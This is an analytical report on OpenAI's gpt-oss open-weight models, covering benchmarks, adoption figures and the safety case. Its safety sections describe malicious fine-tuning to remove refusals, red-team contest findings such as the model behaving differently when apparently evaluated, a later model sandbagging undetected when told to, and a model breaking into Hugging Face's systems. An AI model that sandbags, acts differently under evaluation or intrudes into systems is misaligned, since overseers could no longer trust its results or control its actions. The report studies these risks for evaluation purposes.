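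The Chinese models were much larger. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token, and its file is more than ten times the size of gpt-oss-120b's. No other model that could run on a single H100 chip scored as high as gpt-oss-120b. It also used a quarter as many tokens as o4-mini on the same tests. Hosting companies charged a median of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, about a seventh of OpenAI's price for o4-mini.

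Willison reviewed the models favourably on release day in "OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good". People liked the models' speed at the start, and gpt-oss-120b is still fast. In Artificial Analysis' 2026 comparison, *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b*, it produced about 205 tokens a second at low effort, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced 57 at medium effort.

Other early users complained that the models knew too little about the world, refused harmless requests, did better on benchmarks than in real work, and behaved differently depending on which company hosted them.

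### Which complaints held up

The complaint about thin knowledge has the best support, from both OpenAI's SimpleQA results and a later benchmark, Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience. AA-Omniscience adds points for correct answers, deducts them for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer, so a negative score means more wrong answers than right ones. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*, gpt-oss-120b scored −49 and Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper closed models from 2026, scored −10. When gpt-oss was released, Artificial Analysis had seen "no particular areas of weakness", but it had not yet introduced this test.

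The complaint about refusals is harder to judge. OpenAI tested the models on difficult conversations in eleven categories of forbidden content, and gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers more often than o4-mini in nine of them. A model that gives fewer unsafe answers may well refuse more innocent requests too, but this test counts only unsafe answers, so it can't confirm that gpt-oss does.

One form of the suspicion that OpenAI tuned the models to benchmarks is that they had memorised test questions. The evidence is mostly against this. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, eight months after the main training text ends, and gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5% on it without tools, close to its 95.8% on the 2024 contest. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI might have used newer problems in the later stages of training. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis measured 20% for the model, while OpenAI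 had reported 14.9% without tools. The two may not have tested under identical conditions, but if OpenAI had inflated its score, the outside result would probably have been lower.

The complaint has more merit if it means that the models are much better at contest-style problems than at ordinary work. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete business tasks in office software, gpt-oss-120b scored 0% and Luna scored 50%. On version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, gpt-oss-120b also scored 0%, though Luna scored only 12%. These are poor results for a model that OpenAI promoted for agents, but they date from 2026, and every developer had improved its agents a good deal since the model's release in 2025. A fair test would compare gpt-oss with Qwen3 and R1, its contemporaries, on questions that none of the three developers had seen.

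The quality of gpt-oss varies between hosting companies because the models work properly only if the host's software arranges every message in the harmony format, passes on the effort setting and removes chains of thought from earlier turns. In the model card, OpenAI called correct use of the format "critical" to getting the models' best performance. A host that makes a mistake in any of these steps will serve a worse model from the same weights, and its customers may blame OpenAI. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis counted 15 companies selling access to gpt-oss-120b.

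### The later open models are specialised tools

OpenAI's next open-weight language models were based on gpt-oss. On 29 October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, again in two sizes and under Apache 2.0, for sorting acceptable content from unacceptable. Most content filters are trained on thousands of labelled examples but not on the rules behind the labels, so a developer who changes the rules has to retrain the filter. gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the text to be judged, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, and gives a verdict with its reasoning, which the developer can check. A video game forum could write a policy against discussing cheats and later revise it without retraining the model.

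OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the models beat a version of the much stronger GPT-5 on an internal test that required applying several policies at once. They came out slightly behind it on ToxicChat, a public benchmark. OpenAI admitted that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. OpenAI itself uses small, fast filters to pick out suspicious content, then runs a similar internal model on what they find.

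In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model designed to find and mask personal details in text. Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter, a New Model That Auto-Redacts Sensitive Data* puts its size at about 1.5 billion weights, with 50 million active at a time, and lists eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. The model suits the mix of open and closed models that OpenAI seems to favour. For example, a clinic could use it to strip the names from its notes on its own computer and then send the rest to a closed model. OpenAI's page on Hugging Face also lists circuit-sparsity, a research model with 0.4 billion weights.

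None of these replaces gpt-oss as a general-purpose model, and OpenAI had apparently released no replacement by early December 2026. In April, OpenAI still described gpt-oss-120b on its Hugging Face page as its most advanced open model. Its list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes several versions of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 but no open-weight model. In a late October lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) gave a timeline of important open-weight releases on which gpt-oss is OpenAI's only entry. In August 2026, OpenAI published speed results for its own new chip, and gpt-oss-120b was among the models it ran (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*).

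This sixteen-month gap counts against the idea that OpenAI mainly wanted to serve customers who must keep their data local. It also makes a sustained effort to compete with Chinese open models look unlikely, since those have improved enormously and OpenAI has not responded. A single release followed by small tools better fits a concern for reputation or a one-time answer to DeepSeek. OpenAI could overturn this reading by releasing another open-weight model.

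### Where gpt-oss ranks in late 2026

gpt-oss-120b is now far from the top. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index in October, with harder tests and 60% of the weight on evaluations whose questions or answers are private. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 46. On the same version, Artificial Analysis gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 4. The model hasn't become worse since it scored 58 in 2025. Artificial Analysis has replaced the tests with much harder ones, so only scores from the same version are comparable.

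Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has become the best American open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a related index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Ergo scored 323 on that index, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 and the closed Claude Fable 5.2, which led with 368.

Part of the gap is due to size. According to Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Even at 4.25 bits each, they would take up about 1,490 gigabytes and need nineteen 80-gigabyte chips. A buyer with one chip would instead compare gpt-oss-120b with open models of between 40 and 150 billion weights, and it does better against those. The median score for that group is 4 after rounding, the same as gpt-oss-120b's, although Artificial Analysis places gpt-oss in the lower part of the group. However,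 gpt-oss-120b has lost its advantage of using few tokens. On the new tests it writes somewhat more than the median model of its size and takes 6.4 minutes per task, against a median of 4.5. Newer designs also perform better with less computing. Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that the American start-up Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 20, and no model with as few active weights scored higher.

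gpt-oss has also lost most of its price advantage over OpenAI's own closed models. On the previous version of the index, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.6 Luna 38 points and gpt-oss-120b 12, at almost the same average price per token. gpt-oss-120b still costs less per task, at 11 cents against 18, because it generates fewer tokens. Saving seven cents per task would be a poor reason for most customers who can use an API to choose it.

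## How did OpenAI decide the release was safe enough?

OpenAI can assess a closed model together with the safeguards around it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the safeguards and train the model to be better at something harmful. So before releasing a model's weights, OpenAI has to assess how dangerous an attacker could make it.

Developers of open-weight models had mostly run an easier test, measuring how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google reported such refusal rates for Gemma, and Meta for Llama 3. These rates don't cover modified versions, which can be far more dangerous. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes, from half a billion to 405 billion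 weights, and measured their dangerous abilities before and after. The difference grew with model size, presumably because a larger model can provide more dangerous information once it stops refusing.

A study by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

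### The threshold and the two questions

The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's policy for rating its models' dangerous abilities. It covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A model rates High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the next level, Critical, also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, oversees the policy and recommends safeguards.

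OpenAI can release a closed model that it treats as High if it runs protections on its own servers, as it did when it launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and treated it as High in biology. The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable protections to offer, so a High classification comes close to ruling out release.

OpenAI first confirmed that gpt-oss-120b, as released, did not reach High in any of the three categories. It then asked two further questions:

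- Could an attacker fine-tune the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity?
- Would the release significantly advance what open models could already do in biology?

The second question is about marginal risk. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a model well below High might still be the best open model available. Wallace and colleagues say they gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company can do little once the weights are out.

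OpenAI did not try malicious fine-tuning for self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to the High capability threshold in that area, and OpenAI doubted that a little extra training would change that.

### Playing the attacker

The hypothetical attacker was a skilled group with good training software, data on the harmful subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the expertise and computing to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The assumed lack of computing seems a little odd given that budget, since the training run for gpt-oss-120b would itself have cost about $4 million at rental prices, so the group's main shortage would be expertise.

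OpenAI also gave the simulated attacker the software it uses to train its own reasoning models, which few real attackers have. It trained one version of gpt-oss-120b only to stop refusing requests. That version answered nearly every unsafe prompt and kept its performance on GPQA, a science benchmark. OpenAI trained two more versions to specialise in particular areas.

OpenAI trained the biology version on questions from public and internal datasets and gave it a web browser, because earlier OpenAI models had done much better on such tests when they could search. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team added training on that task. OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles that hide a piece of text behind a security flaw. This version could use a command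 line and a browser, but OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

### Could it reach High?

OpenAI compared the biology version with human experts on five tests.

| Test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
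| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: mistakes in published lab procedures | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The model was good at answering questions but much weaker at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. The released version scored zero on questions that required long written answers because it refused to answer them, so testing only that version would have missed the model's ability to do so.

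OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues found that the biology version scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and lower on their other tests. In the model card, o3 is ahead on the multiple-choice questions too, though the study used a near-final copy of gpt-oss and its numbers are not exactly comparable. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, also tested the model. The malicious versions averaged about the same as o3 on four automated tests, but SecureBio judged the fine-tuned model less reliable and less thorough overall.

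OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and also roughly halved several sets of biology-related text. To check the effect of the halving, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut this way, after removing refusals from both. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the reduction had little effect. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker who restored the missing text might therefore also gain little, but they list restoring it among the steps that could raise the scores.

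In cybersecurity, malicious fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts worked. By that measure, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. On five exercises that simulate an attack on a whole network, every model scored 0% without hints.

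Someone who can retry often enough may still succeed, so the team estimated how the success rate would rise with repeated attempts. They modelled the share of challenges solved after *k* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α), where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts were independent, α would equal 1. In practice a model tends to repeat the same failures, so α is smaller and each extra attempt helps less. Using the fitted curve, the team estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded group could manage that in private, but that needing so many attempts would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

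They also explain why the training achieved so little. In biology, most of the gain came from ending refusals and adding the browser. On the cybersecurity tests, the original model had never refused, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up on a promising approach.

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. The model fell well short of High in cybersecurity. The biology result was closer, because the model beat at least some expert benchmarks on three of the five tests, and the conclusion that it was not High depended heavily on its trouble with laboratory procedures. OpenAI added that a text-only model is less useful in a laboratory, where much of the work is visual.

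### Would it add to what was already public?

For the second question, OpenAI ran its biology tests on the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The malicious version of gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but usually by a small margin. It was level with Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice questions, slightly ahead of R1 on ProtocolQA, and indistinguishable from all three on the long written answers. It clearly beat the other three only on TroubleshootingBench, where the unmodified gpt-oss clearly beat them too. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, though Wallace and colleagues allowed that it might advance them slightly.

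Two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out during the testing, and part of OpenAI's safety case depended on them. SecureBio had compared gpt-oss only with R1, and found its malicious version about three to five points better than R1. If OpenAI had finished a few months earlier, it would have had only R1 for comparison, and its safety case would have been less reassuring.

The team did not maliciously fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so it underestimated the worst that they could do. This made gpt-oss look more capable by comparison, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. But gpt-oss-120b also needs far less hardware than R1, so the scores might understate how much an attacker with little hardware would gain from gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count ease of use.

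### What the outside reviewers asked for

Before the final tests, OpenAI showed its plans to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. They saw an early draft of the study, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, and had an hour to question the team. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent.

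Several of these changed the tests. OpenAI added the training on faulty procedures, tried stronger supporting software for the cybersecurity model, replaced an outdated virology test and created TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures a model could not have memorised from the internet because they are not online. OpenAI also reported refusals separately from real failures.

OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several attempts at every test and count the best one, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the High threshold because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap. The third was to add a comparison that counted closed models' refusals as zeros, to show how much an open model could help where closed ones refuse. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse its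 test questions, since most of these are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. That answer is reasonable, but it also implies that the tests are a poor guide to real malicious requests.

METR's published account (2025) is the best guide to how much the review can support. METR made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR counts eight. The disputed one is probably METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model High, which METR considers only partly met. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

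This matters because the biology result was close. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA seemed likely to determine whether a model counted as High, but outsiders could not check what score would have changed the decision. An earlier version of the test had also overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI had to fix it and retest all the models.

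The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. Under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve METR's public account. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

### The public contest

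On release day, OpenAI also opened a red-teaming contest, in which outsiders attacked gpt-oss-20b to find its faults. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and offered $500,000 in prizes. It drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 teams, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a Munich research centre.

The winning entries found weaknesses in the model. A team that included MCML researcher Shuo Chen finished in the top 20 with a study of systematic flaws in safeguards that rely on the model's own reasoning. Durner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes an entry that won an honorable mention for showing that the model follows its hierarchy of instructions unreliably and behaves inconsistently when it appears to be under evaluation. Durner also singles out a project by Charles Ye and a teammate,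 who found that the model could mistake a user's text for its own reasoning about policy. The closed model o4-mini had the same weakness. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, focused on the risks of whole agent systems built on the model.

The contest's findings could not have influenced the release, because the weights were already public. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, placed the contest in a wider trend of evaluating models alongside rapid product releases. The findings also do not undermine the safety case, because OpenAI had assumed from the beginning that attackers would get past the refusals. They matter more to honest users, such as a company that builds a customer service bot on gpt-oss and wants the original safeguards to work. gpt-oss had already scored poorly at obeying system messages in OpenAI's own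 tests, and the contest gave such a company another reason to add its own safeguards.

### How much the tests can prove

A low score after malicious fine-tuning shows that OpenAI failed to make the model dangerous, but someone else might succeed. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and their tools basic, and that other researchers have got better results by splitting a task among several agents. They did try several alternatives. Neither training on a stronger model's successful solutions nor having the model choose among several possible next steps added more than four points in cybersecurity, and taking a vote among many answers did not help in biology. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, so the results are good evidence about what a capable group could have done in the summer of 2025.

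OpenAI's study is weaker evidence about later years. The weights stay the same, but the software around them and the methods for training them improve, and better software might partly fix the model's failures in cybersecurity. A later user may also have more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR gives an example that the study did not cover, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result, which others then build on.

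The best reply is that open models have improved even faster. An attacker in late 2026 would do better to start with Kimi K3.1 Pro than to spend millions improving gpt-oss. This argument is convincing for gpt-oss, and it makes the 2025 decision look safe in hindsight. But it holds only because other developers kept releasing stronger models, and it could be used to excuse any release that was soon followed by a better one.

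Wallace and colleagues recognized that a series of such releases could add up to High or Critical, and warned developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's first question is meant to account for absolute risk. If the company holds to it, OpenAI will keep the weights of any model that reaches High private, even if many rivals have published similar models.

However, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". It is hard to see how an open release could meet that last condition, since OpenAI's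 published weights would be about as unprotected as anyone else's.

OpenAI also judged its own product. Its staff designed and ran most of the tests, its leaders sat on the committee that interpreted them, and it was eager to release the model. The rules left plenty of room for judgement. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also describes misuse as a relatively low-stakes problem for models behind an API, because the developer would probably notice small abuses and withdraw the model before large ones occurred. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss in this way, because people can keep using the weights they have downloaded.

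To its credit, OpenAI published its method, many unflattering results and the urgent advice it had rejected. Anyone with enough money and skill can also repeat the experiment, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model. But they can do so only after the release, when a different result would come too late to stop it. Disclosing the thresholds in advance would have had little downside for OpenAI and would have removed much of the doubt.

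### Could the method clear a model of 2026?

In 2025 Wallace and colleagues predicted that if progress continued, even small open models might reach High. OpenAI's closed models began reaching High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for an unreleased model called Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that rating.

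OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A year earlier, o3 and gpt-oss had not completed any simulated network attacks unaided.

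OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September because it considered the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's account in *Path to Astra* and its *Safety overview* (2026) show that most of these safeguards depend on OpenAI running the model.

| Safeguard on GPT-6 Astra | What would happen to it if OpenAI published the weights |
|---|---|
| Trained refusal of harmful requests | Users could remove it |
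| Classifiers that detect misuse | Each user or host would decide whether to run them |
| Stricter limits for high-risk accounts | OpenAI would have no accounts to assess |
| Monitoring that stops unauthorised actions | Users would have to build their own |
| Advanced cybersecurity work for selected testers first | Everyone would have access at once |
| Encryption of stored copies of the model | It would no longer protect anything |

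Astra's refusals are the only safeguard that would remain if OpenAI released the weights, and even with them the model resisted only 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. Astra fails the first question even without malicious fine-tuning. Under its current policy, OpenAI could not release the weights unless someone invented safeguards that survive tampering.

The decision is harder for a smaller model. In 2025 OpenAI could argue that the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was safe largely because it did no better than o3, which was already rated below High. A new open model that stayed below o3 would be easy to clear but would attract few users, since today's best open models are far ahead of gpt-oss. A model good enough to compete might well fall between o3 and the models that OpenAI has rated High. The decision would then depend on the exact thresholds, which OpenAI has not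 published. This may be one reason gpt-oss still has no successor, although OpenAI has not said so.

The two questions could now have opposite answers, because a model as capable as the best Chinese ones might add little to what people can already download and still count as High. The policy may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its framework after another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds.

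Low scores have also become somewhat less trustworthy. OpenAI reports that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. Those results don't show the model doing this without being told to, and in OpenAI's tests it respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor. But evaluators who clear a model because it failed a set of tasks need some assurance that it was performing as well as it could.

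OpenAI offers its strongest security tools to defenders without giving them the weights. In *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026), it invites security teams to apply to a trusted-access programme. The open models it has released since gpt-oss are narrow enough to avoid the problem. OpenAI did not repeat the malicious fine-tuning for gpt-oss-safeguard, the content filter built on gpt-oss. It relied on the 2025 result because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data.

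## How widely has gpt-oss been used, by whom and for what?

Nobody knows how many people use gpt-oss. OpenAI can't see the copies that people run on their own machines, so it knows little more than outsiders do. Anyone can see how often people download the files from Hugging Face, how many derivatives they publish there, and how many tokens some hosting services process.

By 23 May 2026, gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million downloads and gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 open language models released since ChatGPT. Only eight models on the report's lists had more downloads than gpt-oss-20b, and all eight were much smaller, with about 8 billion weights or fewer.

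### Why a download is not a user

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, and much of this traffic is automatic. Many software teams run tests whenever someone changes their code, and a test may download a model again each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses five years of the site's download records. It gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

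Small models gain most from this because they take few computing resources to load. Lambert and Brand suspect that models with unusual designs gain too, since developers load them to check that their software can handle the design. gpt-oss used an unfamiliar four-bit format and its own message format, so some of its downloads were probably for such tests.

Other errors make the count too low. A company can download the weights once and serve thousands of employees from that copy. Cloud companies keep their own copies, and some users get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. People who run models on a laptop often choose a version that someone else has converted for that use. In the first days after the release, OpenAI's page for gpt-oss-20b had about 2 million downloads, and three converted copies from LM Studio and Unsloth, which prepare models for desktop use,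 had almost 1.5 million more. *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025) leaves converted copies out of its totals.

Which developer ranks first in downloads can depend on which models are counted. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published a chart showing OpenAI with more downloads than any other developer. Lambert and Brand traced the lead to GPT-2, which was released in 2019 and is still downloaded heavily. They exclude it because they count only models released after ChatGPT.

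Derivatives are better evidence of real work, since someone had to make each one. But many have no users, so Lambert and Brand count only those with more than five downloads. The count can also miss private use, because a company that fine-tunes a model for itself has no reason to publish the result.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many hosting companies, can measure use directly, in tokens, but its customers are not typical. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data and found that the user base was limited and the figures were skewed towards models that people can't easily reach through an API elsewhere. Some of the traffic is also unpaid, because OpenRouter has offered a free version of gpt-oss-120b alongside the paid one.

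None of these measures covers private use. A hospital or ministry that wants to keep its data on site might download gpt-oss once and then run it offline, and the records would look the same as if a student had tried the model for five minutes. OpenAI said it released gpt-oss partly for such institutions, so the figures leave out one of its intended uses.

### From the first week to May 2026

gpt-oss was popular immediately. It reached Hugging Face's top 50 in less than a day, as Ríos (2025), in *OpenAI's New Open Source model hits HF's Top 50*, reported. The five most popular versions, including the converted copies, soon had about 3.9 million downloads between them. DeepSeek's R1 and the smaller models released with it had about 3 million in their first week, in January 2025, along with 550 derivatives. Some of the difference may simply reflect a larger audience, because the number of Hugging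 Face users nearly doubled during 2025.

At launch, software makers had trouble supporting the models' four-bit format and complicated use of tools, which contributed to the early complaints about quality. Most of these problems seem to have been solved by October. Lambert and Brand counted 5.6 million downloads of gpt-oss-20b and 3.2 million of gpt-oss-120b in the month to 18 October 2025, and got "very strong feedback" when they asked developers about the models.

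At the end of 2025, the two gpt-oss models together had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models, or as all of Mistral's. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, called them the only models from a new provider in the second half of 2025 that showed early signs of shifting the overall balance.

Lambert and Brand's figures for gpt-oss-120b make it possible to check whether interest then fell. The last column is calculated from their totals.

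| Days after release | Total downloads | Average per 30 days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10.3 million | 3.4 million |
| 180 | 21.5 million | 3.7 million |
| 291 (23 May 2026) | 37.8 million | 4.4 million |

Downloads sped up over these nine and a half months. Copies of the model's Hugging Face page also show an increase, from 3.6 million downloads in the previous month in late September to 4.6 million in March 2026. This is unusual, since Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review of the site that interest in an open model typically peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average.

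However, total downloads of the models in *The ATOM Report* rose sixfold in the year to March 2026, so gpt-oss-120b could gain downloads every month and still lose share. Automated tests may also account for some of the increase in gpt-oss-120b's downloads, since developers keep running them for as long as they want their software to support the model.

By late May gpt-oss-120b had also overtaken R1 itself in downloads. R1 had 24.8 million, despite coming out more than six months earlier. R1 needs far more hardware to run, which probably explains much of the difference.

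### Beside Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Nemotron

gpt-oss did well for a pair of models, but Alibaba publishes dozens of Qwen models in every size. Lambert and Brand's totals up to March 2026 show how far ahead it is. They cover different periods, so the older families have an advantage.

| Family | Developer | Downloads | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 942.1 million | November 2023 |
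| Llama | Meta | 476.0 million | November 2023 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 118.0 million | July 2025 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 79.0 million | August 2025 |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | 30.7 million | August 2025 |

In February 2026, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads. OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese developers Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) had 32.8 million combined, about as many as six small Qwen3 models.

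Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. By March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Qwen accounted for more than four-fifths of the Chinese total, and without it China would have been well behind. gpt-oss contributed roughly a ninth of the American total in less than eight months, while much of the rest came from Llama models that Meta had stopped updating. OpenAI's release helped the American position substantially but did not come close to reversing the trend.

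The gap is wider for derivatives. Of the new ones that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026, 69% were based on Qwen and 11% on Llama. Interconnects lists Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek as the five sources of most fine-tuned models, and OpenAI is not among them. There are two likely reasons. OpenAI released no base models, and a student with one graphics card can fine-tune a Qwen model of 4 billion weights much more easily than the smaller gpt-oss model, which has 21 billion. People seem to use gpt-oss mostly as OpenAI released it.

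On OpenRouter, Chinese developers' share of the tokens processed by leading open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek had 31.1% that month and the phone maker Xiaomi 27.2%. Llama's share had fallen to zero from 37.4% a year earlier, although people were still downloading it in huge numbers. Lambert and Brand had data only for each month's ten most used open models, so a model with steady but modest traffic could be missing.

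Chinese models were still ahead in the middle of 2026. The six most popular models on OpenRouter, open or closed, all came from Chinese companies, according to *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (Long, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The article also cites figures from Vercel, a company that runs websites and applications for developers, showing that open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on its platform in June.

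### The Relative Adoption Metric

Raw totals favour whoever publishes the most small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*, and OpenAI has no general-purpose open model that small. To compare like with like, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, which measures a model against others of similar size at the same age:

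RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) ÷ *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here *D* is the number of downloads that model *m* had *t* days after its release, and *b* is its size class. The target for that class, *C*₁₀, is the number of downloads that the tenth most downloaded model had at the same age. Lambert and Brand choose the tenth from a pool of up to 20 popular models in each of seven size classes. A score of 1 means that the new model has as many downloads as the tenth had at that age. They use the tenth rather than the average because one extremely popular model would make the average far too high.

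gpt-oss-120b belongs to the class between 100 and 250 billion weights. After 180 days it had 21.5 million downloads, and the target for its class was about 1.06 million. Dividing the first number by the second gives a score of about 20.3.

DeepSeek OCR, a model of 3 billion weights that reads text from images, had almost exactly as many downloads at the same age, 21.4 million. But it scored only 2.3, because the target for models with 1 to 5 billion weights was about 9.3 million.

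Lambert and Brand describe gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super as exceptional, at roughly 17 to 20 times their target. That range fits some ages better than others:

| Days after release | gpt-oss-120b | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| 14 | 10.2 | 19.4 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 7.3 |
| 60 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 6.7 |
| 90 | 21.7 | | |
| 180 | 20.3 | | |

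The jump between 60 and 90 days is smaller than it looks. Downloads of gpt-oss-120b rose by almost 60% in that month, but the target stayed at about 475,000. Lambert and Brand never lower a target as models age. If the tenth-highest count is lower at 90 days than at 60, which can happen because fewer models have 90 days of history, they keep the 60-day number.

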